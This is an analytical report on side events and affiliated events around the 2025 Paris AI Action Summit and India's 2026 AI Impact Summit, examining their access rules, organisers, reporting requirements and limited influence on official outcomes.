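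The congress was one of several side events in AI in the city, a day of talks at ENS. Another was the launch of a coalition to connect citizens' assemblies with international bodies such as the United Nations, led by the participation consultancy Missions Publiques and a Stanford University laboratory (ENS's *Lancement de la Coalition mondiale pour une gouvernance inclusive de l'IA*). ENS was also close to the summit's organisers, as Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy, was president of its board.

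### Africa, in public and in private

At least four meetings on 11 February dealt with AI in Africa or involved African governments, and they varied greatly in how open they were. The Council of Europe's workshop on African engagement in AI governance was the easiest to follow remotely. The Council provided its Paris office for the workshop and, according to its *2025 AI Action Summit*, broadcast the discussion online in English and French. The workshop came after a signing ceremony for the Council's treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

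AFD, the French state's development agency, held an event on AI for developing countries in its auditorium, with online registration. Togo's digital minister, Cina Lawson, and the French digital ambassador, Henri Verdier, co-hosted it. Verdier was also the summit's envoy for global governance, so this was another side event led by one of the summit's planners.

The other two were private. Digital ministers from Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 countries, met at the Hôtel de la Marine. In the evening, government leaders, media executives and technology entrepreneurs attended an invitation-only dinner at a private club to discuss disinformation in Africa. They met under the Chatham House rule, which allows people to repeat what they heard but not to identify who said it. The organisers were the Paris Peace Forum, the French-African Foundation, a public affairs firm called Concerto and the publisher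 Jeune Afrique, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *The Forum's Program*.

A researcher or campaigner from Nairobi could watch one of the day's discussions online but had little chance of joining the ministers' private discussion afterwards, though privacy can help ministers speak frankly.

### A reception with Boston Consulting Group

The Peace Forum had opened its own week on Sunday 9 February with a "Cockt.ai.l" reception, co-hosted with the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group. It ran from 6pm to 10pm at the Hôtel Le Marois, a mansion close to the Grand Palais. *The Forum's Guide to the AI Action Summit* (Paris Peace Forum, 2025) says the aim was to welcome participants and celebrate international cooperation on AI.

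The guide does not list the reception's speakers, who could attend, or how the two hosts, Boston Consulting Group and the Peace Forum, split the cost. Both hosts could benefit from the reception even if it produced no report or declaration. Boston Consulting Group advises companies and governments, many of which had sent people to Paris, and the Peace Forum depends on bringing such people together. Guests who met a minister there could raise a subject before the summit opened the next morning.

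### OpenAI and the AI Fringe come to Paris

OpenAI brought an event series called "AI Economics" to Station F on the day of the leaders' plenary. OpenAI (2025) announced that it would bring together policymakers and leading thinkers on the economics of innovation. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, and its chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, spoke, and a discussion of infrastructure and energy followed. The French labour minister, Astrid Panosyan-Bouvet, gave the closing remarks, according to Renaissance Numérique, whose board member Aude Schoentgen attended.

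The subject suited OpenAI because the officials who came to learn about AI and growth were also potential customers. At a briefing on the sidelines of the summit, possibly the same event, OpenAI staff said they hoped to provide more services to governments and were advising them on preparing whole economies for AI. MLex, a news service on regulation, reported that they also promoted "democratic AI" as an alternative to systems from autocratic countries.

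OpenAI organised the party at Station F with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and H Company, a French start-up. The chipmaker AMD and the software company SAP supported it. Guests needed an invitation from a host or partner. Varza ended a blog post about the week with a code from AMD that would admit 50 more people.

Other companies mainly lent space. Meta provided its Paris office for a 5 February meeting of the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development (OpenMined's *Reflections on the 2025 AI Action Summit*).

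The AI Fringe also held an event in Paris, this time with the host's recognition. On the morning of 11 February it ran a one-hour panel on trustworthy AI with the law firm Clifford Chance, which described it as "exclusive" and an officially accredited side event. By then the Fringe had 26 partners, including Google DeepMind and two newer ones, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The organisers still said they wanted to include less represented voices, but a breakfast-time panel for a law firm's guests was poorly suited to that aim.

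### The counter-summit and other opposition

Critics of the summit held a "counter-summit" at the Théâtre de la Concorde, near the Grand Palais, on the afternoon of 10 February. Éric Sadin, a philosopher who writes about digital technology, devised the event and organised it with the SNJ, a journalists' union.

The seven themes were the environment, education, public services, writing, news, images and the voice. About 20 speakers, including teachers, translators, dubbing artists and actors, were to describe how AI was already affecting their work. The magazine Nouvel Hay (2025) also announced that the mayor of Paris, Anne Hidalgo, would attend. Nineteen organisations of writers, illustrators, composers, photographers and other creative workers gave their support in a statement from the Intersyndicale artistes-auteur·ices (2025). They objected to the "pillage" of creative works and to insecure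 employment, and accused the official summit of promoting AI uncritically.

Unlike Britain in 2023, France had made work one of the summit's themes, along with culture. The counter-summit's organisers wanted people whose jobs were at risk to give a different answer to questions already on the official agenda. Neither the statement nor the magazine identified who paid for the event or the theatre.

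heise online's *France* reported that several French groups, including the digital rights organisation La Quadrature du Net, the campaign group Attac and the trade union Solidaires, formed a coalition called Hiatus just before the summit. Their manifesto, La Quadrature du Net's *Launch of the Hiatus Coalition, to Resist AI and its World*, called for resistance to the widespread use of AI and promised joint action over the following months. Pause IA, the French branch of PauseAI, planned a public forum for the weekend before the summit but was still looking for an auditorium when it wrote *Solutions Forum for Human-Compatible AI* for potential partners. Its message was more hopeful than that of Hiatus, as it wanted to show that people could still steer AI towards a good future.

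### Tickets, travel and clashing hours

Konstantinos Komaitis's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts but limited opportunities* (DFRLab, 2025) reports that civil society organisations found it extremely difficult to get into the Grand Palais. It adds that governments did not deal directly with other participants on the first day and met behind closed doors on the second. DFRLab is part of the Atlantic Council, which had a place on the side-event list, so this criticism came from an organisation with better access than most.

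Some critics of companies spoke at the official summit. Christy Hoffman, general secretary of the union federation UNI Global, and Gilbert Houngbo, head of the International Labour Organization, said that workers should take part in decisions about AI. Guillaume Faury, chief executive of Airbus, replied that the technology was changing too fast for companies to fix their plans in multi-year labour contracts. Speaking on a panel did not give Hoffman or Houngbo a role in writing the summit's statement.

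Entry to official side events was free, but many organisers chose their guests. The OECD's meeting on standards and risk management on the afternoon of 11 February was by invitation only, while its event on disinformation the previous day had open registration (OECD). Even organisations that received many invitations faced clashes, because the charter confined official daytime side events to 11 February, the same day as the leaders' plenary and the Business Day. Anyone who stayed until the end of the civil society morning missed most of the session on AI safety institutes, all of the launch at ENS and the AI Fringe panel. After lunch, the Public AI Congress overlapped with the meetings at the OECD and AFD, and the Peace Forum held a round table on AI and cybersecurity from 2:30pm.

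Errors in the event listings made the day harder to plan. AFD advertised its event from 2pm to 4:30pm, but the Peace Forum's guide listed it from 4:30pm to 5pm, so anyone relying on the guide would have arrived as it ended. Of the 73 events in the official list, Ludditus counted 16 with no working link to further information.

Large or local organisations could most easily take part in several events. Renaissance Numérique, based in Paris, organised two side events on 11 February and sent people to five others. A charity from abroad with one delegate might manage two or three, and would also have to pay for travel and a hotel. On 12 February, when everyone had the morning free, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI & Society Institute held a "recovery brunch" for about 30 civil society experts, who compared notes on the summit and discussed how to work together more effectively.

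### Festival, trade fair or inclusive summit?

Reporters found the atmosphere very different from that at Bletchley Park. Kahn (2025), in *The Paris AI Action Summit was a fork in the road*, called the week an "AI festival", with "glitzy" corporate events and a late-night dance party at the foreign ministry. Axios thought the Business Day looked more like TechCrunch Disrupt, a start-up conference, than the earlier summits on AI safety. In *What happened at the Paris AI Summit*, the computer scientist Alistair Knott, who attended, contrasted the leaders' meeting with a "rather cheesy media event" in the Grand Palais, a huge hall where visitors wandered around and the panels lacked energy.

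The organisers wanted the week to be something of a showcase, so by their standards crowds and company stands were signs of success. Bouverot wrote in the press kit that France would spend a week presenting uses of AI in every field to demystify the technology, and called the summit unprecedented in its inclusiveness. Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, was pleased that the Business Day would let companies show practical uses. *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, published afterwards by Business France, the state's trade and investment agency, described the summit as an opportunity for partnerships and exports.

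Matt Clifford, who had helped plan the Bletchley summit, also liked the change. At a panel hosted by the Tony Blair Institute, he said it was exciting to see the French team "blowing it up", which Kahn understood as praise for widening the agenda. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Axios that people were excited and thought they might find a way to make AI safe. Both had reasons to welcome more attention to economic opportunities, since Clifford was a technology investor and Altman's company sold AI products.

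Müller and Spielkamp run AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for accountability in the use of AI. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, they complained of "Big Tech party beats that never stop pounding". They refused to join the new coalition on sustainable AI because it imposed no enforceable obligations, but they welcomed the attention the summit gave to AI's environmental harms.

Fortune (2025) found the talk at the venues and late-night events "sobering" because many guests were worried that Europe was falling behind in AI. Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI thought the right people had come and were discussing safety and responsibility, even if the official measures brought no tangible progress. According to CSIS, however, companies and investors were showing their products and looking for business, while everyone else seemed to be at "an entirely separate, although very lively, summit".

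## What did official recognition in Paris require, and did side events reach the summit?

France let recognised organisers use the summit's logo if they offered free entry, promoted the summit and submitted a written report afterwards. It did not promise them any say in the summit's texts. Daytime side events took place on 11 February, after governments had settled the wording of the summit's statement, so they could not have changed it. There is no public sign that the French government published the organisers' reports or passed them to India, the next host.

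Around 100 earlier events, known as the Road to the Summit, had a better chance of influencing the summit's outcome. But the organisers whose events are easiest to trace also sat on the committees that prepared the summit, so it is hard to tell whether the events themselves made any difference.

### The charter's rules

The version of the AI Action Summit charter still online is a copy on the website of the Boston Global Forum, an American think tank. The summit team could amend the charter, so this may not be the final text. It has six articles:

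| Article | What organisers had to do or accept |
|---|---|
| 1. Alignment with the summit | Show a connection with the summit's five themes, advance knowledge or consensus about AI, and hold the event on 11 February in or near Paris |
| 2. Inclusivity and diversity | Include people from different sectors and disciplines, pay particular attention to gender, try to remove barriers to attendance, charge nothing and pay all the costs |
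| 3. Contribution to the AI community | Encourage people in the field to take part and work together |
| 4. Selection | Describe the event, its format and its conditions of entry, explain how it met the criteria, and accept the decision of a committee from the summit team |
| 5. Rights and obligations | Use the logo within the graphic guidelines, expect no state support, submit a paper on the results afterwards, and promote the summit and its objectives |
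| 6. Revocation | Risk losing recognition for violating the charter's principles or failing to keep their commitments |

The thematic test was easy to pass because almost any serious discussion of AI touches on the public interest, work, innovation, trust or governance. This left the committee a lot of discretion. The charter has no scoring system, no reserved places for particular kinds of organiser and no right of appeal. There does not seem to be a public list of rejected applications, which would show whether the committee turned away critics or only weak proposals.

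Free entry helped people who could not afford a conference ticket, but it also prevented charities from selling tickets to pay for a hall. The charter did not forbid sponsorship or borrowed rooms, so organisers with their own premises or generous supporters had an advantage. Organisers could still choose their guests, although they had to state the conditions of participation when they applied.

The diversity rule was similarly loose. It mentioned sectors, disciplines and gender but set no numbers, and it did not mention nationality or income.

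Applicants were told that they "should not expect" financial or other help from the French government, but ministries could still help events they liked. The ecology ministry hosted the forum on sustainable AI, and the foreign ministry supported the Council of Europe's workshop on Africa. Most other organisers received no such help.

Groups that thought the summit was doing harm, such as the artists and unions behind the counter-summit, could hardly have accepted the duty to promote the summit and its objectives. But the charter did not ban criticism, and some recognised organisers invited it. One question for discussion at Renaissance Numérique's civil society morning was whether civil society had been "successfully and meaningfully involved" in the preparations for Paris.

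The threat of revocation mattered mainly before an event, when losing the logo would have been embarrassing and might have put off speakers. Afterwards the summit team had little left to revoke, so it had no strong way to make an organiser submit the required paper.

### What happened to the reports?

The charter's only sentence on the reports required organisers to submit a paper "summarizing the results achieved" after their event. It sets no deadline, length or format, and gives no indication of who would read the papers or what they would do with them. The requirement did not connect organisers with anyone drafting a text, so it did not give them a way to contribute to one.

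In a November 2024 note to EU ministers, France scheduled partner events around Paris for 11 February, "at the same time" as the leaders' plenary. Renaissance Numérique's guests were due to discuss their wish list until 11:45am that day. The summit closed in the early afternoon, according to Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*. The AI Standards Hub helped organise three official side events at the OECD, which ran from 1pm to 7:30pm. One panel, on human rights in technical standards, started at 5:20pm, hours after the leaders had finished.

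The opening paragraph of the final statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) mentions civil society, companies and researchers among those who gathered in Paris, but it does not mention any side events.

After the summit, French officials might still have used the reports to follow up the initiatives launched that week, or given them to India. Sharing them with India would have been easy, because it co-chaired the Paris summit and sat on its steering committee and all five of its working groups, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*. The reports may be in a ministry's files, and Indian officials may have seen some of them. But publishing about 70 short reports would have cost very little, so the lack of any public collection suggests that the French government did not consider them important.

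A few organisers published their own results. The OECD's *Shaping the Future of AI Governance* has recordings and short descriptions of four panels. One panel, on how outsiders could audit AI developers' risk management, included Kilian Gross, who worked on AI policy at the European Commission, and Zaheed Kara of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The OECD wrote that the panel "advanced conversations towards a coordinated global approach", which is too vague to compare with any official text. If the discussion influenced policy, it was more likely to do so through Gross and the EU's own rules than through the summit.

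The civil society morning had a clearer result, because it became the first phase of a survey on AI governance that Renaissance Numérique (2025) published on 2 April, seven weeks after the summit. The organisation had also planned to send the morning's wish list directly to the next hosts instead of relying on the French team to pass it on.

### The Road to the Summit

The French government also recognised events held in other countries and in the months before the summit. The French Foreign Ministry counted about 100 of them, and the press kit presents the side events of 11 February as the last stage of the series. In its note to EU ministers, France described affiliated events as one of several "avenues of contribution", alongside calls for projects and for expert advice. France ran its public consultation separately, so its results are not evidence of what the events achieved.

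Some Road events were early enough to influence the summit. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and charities, held its Policy Forum in September 2024. According to its *Road to the France AI Action Summit*, the forum was an official Road event, and Anne Bouverot, Macron's summit envoy, attended. Australia's National AI Centre held an AI leadership summit in October that also had official recognition. The French working groups, which had been meeting since June, were still developing their proposals when both events took place.

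Other events came too late to have much effect on the statement the leaders signed. Sorbonne University's AI centre and the association Hub France IA arranged an evening of talks on 4 February, called SCAI's *ELEVATE, on the road to the Summit for Action on AI*. EU governments finished approving the statement two days later. The event could still introduce researchers to companies before the summit.

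Organisers could meet the people in charge of the summit without the Road label. Diplomatic Courier's *Global Action Forum* was a small meeting for senior officials from developing countries, meant to help those countries agree on priorities before Paris. It was timed to coincide with the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. The advertised speakers included Bouverot and Martin Tisné, the summit's envoy for public interest AI. Governments could have taken a clear demand from the meeting into the official negotiations, but there is no public record of any resulting change.

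Renaissance Numérique held three private seminars in Geneva, Brussels and Paris between April and October 2024, with more than 40 experts. It published two interim notes, followed on 6 February 2025 by a final report with three proposals for involving civil society in AI governance. The report presented them as measures to consider ahead of the summit (Renaissance Numérique, 2025). The finished proposals came too late for this summit, because EU governments completed their approval of the statement that same day, though people who had attended the seminars could have passed on the ideas earlier.

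According to the foreign ministry, the Road's events "helped prepare" the summit by giving people a chance to discuss its themes. Neither the ministry nor the press kit connects any of the events with a particular decision.

### Committees mattered more than events

According to the press kit, five working groups, one for each theme, were "responsible for jointly building the Summit's outcomes". More than 700 people from governments, companies, universities and charities took part. A steering committee with representatives of about 40 countries and international institutions, as well as business, academia and civil society, met five times to give the groups general guidance.

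Outsiders who could get a place in these groups had a real chance to contribute to the summit. The group on trust included more than 20 countries, about 50 civil society organisations and 30 companies. The group on public interest AI had over 200 members and met three times. Members could make a proposal, hear objections and come back with a better version, which is hard to do at a one-day conference. The organisers also held five meetings for civil society, which more than 500 organisations attended in total, but these were the host's own meetings, not side events.

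Australia and the Partnership on AI both had this kind of access. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* records that Australia sat on the steering committee and on working groups that "led the summit outcomes". It also co-chaired official side events with Malaysia. If an Australian idea ended up in the statement, the country's diplomats could have proposed it directly, without any influence from the October conference.

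After the summit, the Partnership on AI made one of the stronger claims of success. Its post *AI Action Summit: Where Do We Go From Here?* listed four requests its staff had made to governments at events that week: public participation, open research, support for workers, and cooperation between countries on checking AI systems. The Partnership observed that the final statement addressed most of these topics. But the requests were broad and widely shared, and the statement's wording was already settled when the staff made them in Paris. Any influence the Partnership had more likely came from its seat on the steering committee.

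The Partnership made a more specific claim about the Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work, a set of commitments for companies. It wrote that its guidelines had informed the pledge, and it welcomed the explicit protection for data enrichment workers, who label and prepare the data used to train AI. This is plausible, because the Partnership had published guidelines on how companies should treat these workers. But the influence would have come from a document, and the Partnership did not attribute it to an event.

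### Initiatives announced in Paris

Many organisations saved announcements for summit week because journalists and ministers would be there. techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?* lists two large ones among the main results: Current AI, a foundation with $400 million for public-interest AI, and a 91-partner coalition on AI's environmental impact.

France had prepared both well in advance. Its November note proposed three possible main results for the summit, including a global platform for open and inclusive AI, and new information, standards and investment for sustainable AI. On 5 February, before the 11 February side events, Bouverot told a parliamentary committee that the summit would announce a public interest foundation and a coalition for sustainable AI (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères*, 2025).

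The Coalition for Sustainable AI was launched at an official side event, the French Ministry of Ecological Transition's forum on sustainable AI, but it came out of earlier work rather than an agreement among the participants there. The ministry noted in the programme that various organisations had spent the previous months contributing to a paper on how to improve AI's environmental performance. It also had a press kit for the launch, *Lancement d'une coalition mondiale pour une intelligence artificielle durable*, ready for the day. The coalition's *Forum for Sustainable AI* announced that about 200 people from governments, companies, charities and research would attend. The event gave the coalition publicity and perhaps some new supporters.

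Some announcements had no clear connection with any side event. On 10 February, 38 international cultural organisations called for AI development that respects copyright, in a charter that the literary translators' association CEATL published in *Paris 2025 AI Action Summit* (2025). They chose the date to attract attention at the summit.

Earlier activities had more visible effects on the summit's programme. France counted competitions as part of the Road. Its government ran 35 "AI Convergence" challenges in which start-ups, researchers and public bodies developed practical uses of AI. More than 700 people competed for over €1 million in prizes. The teams then showed their work at the Grand Palais on 10 February and at the Business Day.

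The Paris Peace Forum held 14 sessions on AI over two days at its annual meeting in November 2024, according to the Forum's *The Summit*. On the first day of the Paris summit, it held a private session on AI in Africa, which it described as building on the November discussions. This is the clearest case of an earlier event influencing what people discussed during the summit. The Forum was well placed to arrange the session because France had already made it a partner in the official programme.

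### Safety at the side events and in the statement

The side events and the official summit differed in their treatment of AI safety. Yoshua Bengio, who led the international scientific report on AI safety, was "omnipresent" at the side events, according to CSIS. CSIS also thought that safety had disappeared from the official documents, which is a slight overstatement because Australia's summary of the statement still includes "safe" and "secure" among the qualities that AI should have.

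The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, called the declaration vague and urged countries not to sign it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Their criticism suggests that the concerns raised at the safety events did not shape the official agenda.

Most of the side events came too late for leaders to consider their advice and reject it. Safety researchers had been making the same arguments since before the Bletchley Park summit, and civil society groups had places in the working group on trust. The French government knew about these concerns and chose to emphasise other subjects. Holding the side events earlier would have given their organisers a better chance to object, but might not have changed the host's priorities.

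## How did India's pre-summit programme work, and who took part?

Organisations in many countries answered India's call for pre-summit events, and more than 500 events took place before the summit opened. That total includes events run by government bodies and annual conferences that would probably have gone ahead anyway. Outside organisations also obtained rooms at the summit venue for 16–20 February 2026 through a second round of applications.

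### How an event got the summit's logo

IndiaAI, part of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), accepted applications from government agencies, universities, intergovernmental organisations, companies, charities, think tanks and industry associations. It encouraged joint proposals, especially from partners in different countries or sectors. Individuals and informal campaign groups fit none of these categories.

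Almost any format was acceptable, including workshops, panels, hackathons, academic seminars and product demonstrations. Events had to take place between 11 August and 31 January, and could be in person or hybrid but not fully virtual. IndiaAI gave no reason for excluding virtual events. The rule kept cheap webinars out of the programme, but it also shut out groups that could not afford a venue.

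Applicants gave the event's venue, date, topics and conditions of entry on an online form. IndiaAI assessed how well each event fitted the summit's seven themes and how varied its participants would be, especially whether it included underrepresented voices. It also looked for original ideas and a likely effect in the "Global South", the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. IndiaAI also considered the organisation's past record and ability to run an international event, which favoured established bodies over new ones.

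IndiaAI reviewed proposals as they arrived and could prioritise events with earlier dates. It did not guarantee a decision before an event took place, so late applicants might have had to print their programmes without knowing whether they could use the summit's logo.

To use the logo, organisers had to follow the branding rules, obey local law and protect the Indian government against any legal claims arising from the event. IndiaAI asked organisers to "strive" to make events accessible but, unlike the French organisers, did not require free entry. It also allowed closed meetings, and several of the events it recognised were by invitation only.

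Organisers normally paid for everything, including interpretation. In exceptional cases, IndiaAI offered grants of up to 200,000 rupees (a little over $2,000) for an event in India, or 500,000 rupees for one abroad. It paid these only after the event, once it had received a report and invoices, and never more than the organiser had spent. A small charity therefore had to cover the full cost up front and hope to recover some of it. IndiaAI's public listings do not show which events received a grant.

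The reporting rules were stricter than in Paris. Organisers had seven days to send photographs and a summary in a format IndiaAI supplied. IndiaAI could use the material on government websites and in official publications. As in Paris, withdrawing recognition after an event was a weak threat. Losing a grant was a more serious penalty, but few organisers had one.

### What the official totals counted

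The government's figures rose steeply during the winter:

| Date | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | About 300 events | Events already held, in more than 100 cities; 57 were abroad, in over 25 countries |
| 30 January 2026 | More than 480 events | Events already held; 83 were abroad, in 30 countries |
| Undated, before the summit | More than 500 events | Events already held, in India and abroad |
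| Undated, before the summit | Over 1,300 proposals | Applications received, whether or not an event followed |

The first two rows come from two MeitY press conferences, both of which included remarks by S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior official. News On AIR's *India to host AI Impact Summit in February next year* (2025) gives the December total and the number of cities, and AI Spectrum India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 to focus on democratizing AI* gives the overseas figure. The last two rows come from a separate AI Spectrum India report. At the January press conference, the ministry also said that more events would follow until 10 February, ten days after the window in the call closed.

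The 500 events equal about four-tenths of the 1,300 proposals, but IndiaAI's acceptance rate may have been different. The 500 may include government events that nobody had to propose, and the 1,300 may include duplicates and events that IndiaAI approved but the organisers cancelled. IndiaAI does not seem to have published the number of rejections, which would make the rate clear.

The totals mixed outside organisations' events with the government's own. MeitY hosted pre-summit events at the India Mobile Congress, a telecoms trade fair, in October 2025, according to APAC Media's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 Pre-Events Highlight India’s Vision for Responsible AI* (2025). Software Technology Parks of India (STPI), a body under the same ministry, lists ten events that it ran in seven cities. These all count as pre-summit events, since the host organised them to prepare for its summit, but they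 do not show how many outsiders took part.

Some of the outside events were also older than the summit. The Confederation of Indian Industry, a business association, held its 22nd annual health summit as a pre-summit event. IBM did the same with its annual conference on corporate social responsibility (the company's charitable and social programmes). By late December, several technology events run by industry associations and private firms had the summit's pre-event label, according to a news report reposted by LexisNexis. The label may have led the organisers of these conferences to add a session on the summit's themes, but India's scheme started fewer new discussions than the number of events suggests.

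It is also unclear what counted as one event. The technology investor Prosus held a series of round tables in Delhi, Mumbai and Bengaluru over three months, and IndiaAI listed them as a single entry. But STPI listed three events at the same exhibition centre in Bengaluru, including a session where eight start-ups met investors.

### Regional conferences, consultations and competitions

Ministers and officials usually mentioned the pre-summit events alongside three other activities, which had different rules and participants.

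The government held seven regional AI conferences, in Meghalaya, Gujarat, Odisha, Madhya Pradesh, Uttar Pradesh, Rajasthan and Kerala. The Indian news agency ANI described them as a national series. They were the government's own meetings, so outside organisations did not need to apply for affiliation to hold them.

The second strand of the programme was consultation on the summit's themes. More than 600 citizens responded through MyGov, the government's website for public comments, and over 500 organisations took part in other consultations, AI Spectrum India reported. Officials also held brainstorming sessions in Oslo, Tokyo, New York and Paris. For a country of more than 1.4 billion people, 600 responses is very few, but respondents could comment directly on the agenda, unlike audience members at pre-summit panels.

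The government's competitions drew more people. Three "global challenges", YUVAi, AI by HER and AI for All, attracted over 15,000 registrations from 135 countries and about 4,700 entries. There was also a competition for schoolchildren, and start-ups could pitch to investors at the UDAAN event. These activities probably reached more people outside the usual conference circuit than the panels did, but entrants submitted projects rather than opinions on what governments should agree in New Delhi.

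Official publicity cited more than 500 pre-summit events, more than 500 organisations consulted, more than 500 start-ups in the summit's exhibition and around 500 sessions during the summit week. These similar figures are easy to confuse.

A few events are hard to put in a single category. For example, the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at IIT Madras, an engineering university in Chennai, held a day of discussions on 11 December. In *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI*, CeRAI advertised it as an official event of the summit working group on safe and trusted AI. It took place on a university campus, within the period for pre-summit events, but was part of the government's own preparations.

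### Where the events were, and who ran them

IndiaAI listed related events on the web page for each of the summit's themes. IndiaAI's *AI for Economic Growth & Social Good Working Group* has 27 entries, the latest from mid-November 2025. Their main organisers were:

| Type of main organiser | Events |
|---|---|
| Think tanks and non-profit groups | 12 |
| Companies | 5 |
| Universities and colleges | 4 |
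| Government bodies | 4 |
| Industry associations | 2 |

The 27 events are only about a twentieth of the final total, and they are not a random sample. IndiaAI's page for another theme, *Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency*, includes an India–France policy round table in Bengaluru that is not among the 27. Most of the events took place in November, and the balance may also have changed after that.

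Ten of the 27 events were in Delhi and another was in neighbouring Noida. Most of the other Indian events were in large cities such as Mumbai, Bengaluru and Hyderabad, but four were in the smaller cities of Lucknow, Dehradun, Bhubaneswar and Coimbatore. STPI, a government agency, ran three of those four. It later described its event in Kakinada, on the south-eastern coast, as the first major AI summit in the Godavari region.

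Health was the most common subject, with six events. Others dealt with film and the creative industries, climate, education, finance and the effects of AI on jobs. None was mainly about AI safety, which is less surprising because the page is about economic growth. No trade union was a main organiser, although at least three events were about work.

Audience sizes varied widely. The chipmaker Qualcomm reported over 1,300 participants at a forum in Bengaluru with speeches, demonstrations and panels. The Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, invited about 20 people to a closed discussion of cooperation between Britain and India. The official total counts each of these as one event.

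Four of the 27 events were abroad, in London, Barcelona, Cape Town and Nairobi. The Nairobi meeting brought together about 80 people from education companies, charities and funders to discuss AI in African schools. In the government's January figures, about one in six events took place outside India.

Not all overseas events had foreign organisers. The Observer Research Foundation (ORF), an Indian think tank, ran the longest series on record. *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Yadav, Heyes and Sarma, 2026) lists 22 ORF events, 14 of them abroad, in cities including New York, Cairo, Johannesburg, Doha, Geneva, Paris and Dubai. If the government recognised all 14, ORF ran about a sixth of the overseas programme.

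India's diplomats helped with some of these events. ORF's partners included the Indian embassy in Paris, India's mission to the UN in Geneva and, for two events in New Delhi, the foreign ministry. Such meetings presented India's plans to foreign audiences and let them respond, but the Indian government had more say over these meetings than over a conference that a Kenyan or British group planned on its own.

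The spread of events by language cannot be measured because IndiaAI's entries do not give the working language of any event. Organisers had to pay for interpretation, which discouraged them from offering it. India has 22 officially recognised languages, and a discussion of AI for farmers or schoolteachers would reach different people in Odia or Tamil than in English. Inclusion across languages was one of the summit's concerns, so a question about language on the report form would have been useful.

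### A think tank in Mumbai and Geneva

The Centre of Policy Research and Governance (CPRG), an Indian think tank, held a forum on AI in film and media at the National Stock Exchange in Mumbai on 1 November 2025. Film-makers, technologists and cultural theorists discussed what AI could do at each stage from scriptwriting to post-production, and what ethical and legal problems it might cause. ANI's report of a CPRG dialogue on the creative economy at the same venue probably describes the same event.

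Later that month CPRG held a discussion of fair access to AI at the Palais des Nations, the UN's headquarters in Geneva. The co-hosts were the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, and IT for Change, an Indian non-profit group, according to LatestLY's *Geneva Dialogue Stresses Equitable AI Access for Global South*. India's mission to the UN supported the event, where the mission's head, Arindam Bagchi, said he hoped the summit would produce digital tools that other countries could easily adopt.

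The participants in Geneva wanted better teaching about AI, more help for young people who needed new skills, and tools that countries could adapt to their circumstances. The news report is based largely on CPRG's own account and mentions neither a funder nor a published paper.

CPRG describes itself as the only Indian non-governmental organisation to have held an official side event in Paris, and it had held an earlier pre-summit seminar in New Delhi on AI and inclusion. The Indian scheme gave it more opportunities, but it was not one of the newcomers IndiaAI had hoped to attract.

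### A company conference in a New Delhi hotel

IBM held its India CSR Annual Summit at the Le Méridien hotel. The advertised subjects were AI, cloud computing, quantum computing and cybersecurity, and how they could support fair and sustainable growth. IBM sells products or services in all four fields.

IBM said its conference would bring together policymakers, business leaders, teachers and innovators. Attendance was by invitation only, and people who wanted to come had to submit an expression of interest. IBM presumably paid for the event, given its role as organiser and the terms of the call. It used the conference to announce a new initiative, and ANI reported both the announcement and the event's official pre-summit status.

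The arrangement suited both sides because IBM could associate its own programme with a government summit, and the government could add a large American company to its list. Outsiders who wanted to question IBM's view of AI would first have needed an invitation from the company.

Other companies offered more to outsiders. Intel was a partner in an event that AI4India, a public-interest group, ran at IIT Delhi on 23 January 2026. Start-ups and research teams could apply to show their work there. The Tribune's *AI4India announces Pre-Summit Event for AI Impact Summit 2026 at IIT Delhi* (2025) says that IHFC, another partner, would offer selected projects up to 20 million rupees. That maximum is a hundred times the largest grant IndiaAI would pay towards an event in India.

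### A university behind closed doors

Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative held an event in New Delhi on how science, safety and society should feature in preparations for the summit. It organised the event with ORF and Carnegie India, the Indian branch of an American think tank. The closed meeting brought together Indian and international experts for speeches and moderated discussions (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Ajay Sood, principal scientific adviser to the Indian government, attended.

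Sood's attendance gave the researchers access to a senior official several months before the summit. Working with two established Indian institutions probably helped them get that access. The organisers did not say who paid.

Carnegie India held its own pre-summit event with the foreign ministry at the Oberoi hotel in December, with closed sessions where officials could speak privately and others that were open to the public. More than 200 people attended the closed sessions and over 1,200 attended the public ones in person or online, according to Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*.

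Indian universities tended to run more practical events. IIM Ahmedabad, a business school, organised a two-day conference with MeitY and the group CoRE-AI, where doctors, hospital managers and technologists discussed the safe use of AI in healthcare. The Armed Forces Medical College in Pune held a workshop that taught medical staff to adapt language models for their own work, and broadcast it to military hospitals. The workshop did not produce recommendations for the summit.

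### The United Nations as partner and host

Intergovernmental organisations could apply to hold pre-summit events, but none was the main organiser of any of the 27 on IndiaAI's page. The UN's office in India is listed as a partner in ORF's two New York events of 24 September, which took place around the annual meeting of the General Assembly. Yadav and colleagues list the Reliance Foundation, the charitable arm of a large Indian company, as the other partner, but do not record how the three divided the cost. At the events, ministers and senior UN staff discussed aid, trade and technology, and India presented its public digital systems as a model for other developing countries.

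The UN was more visible during the summit week than before it. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies held three side events on 18 and 20 February at Bharat Mandapam, the convention centre that hosted the summit. They covered child safety, AI's effects on development, and the use of scientific evidence in international AI governance.

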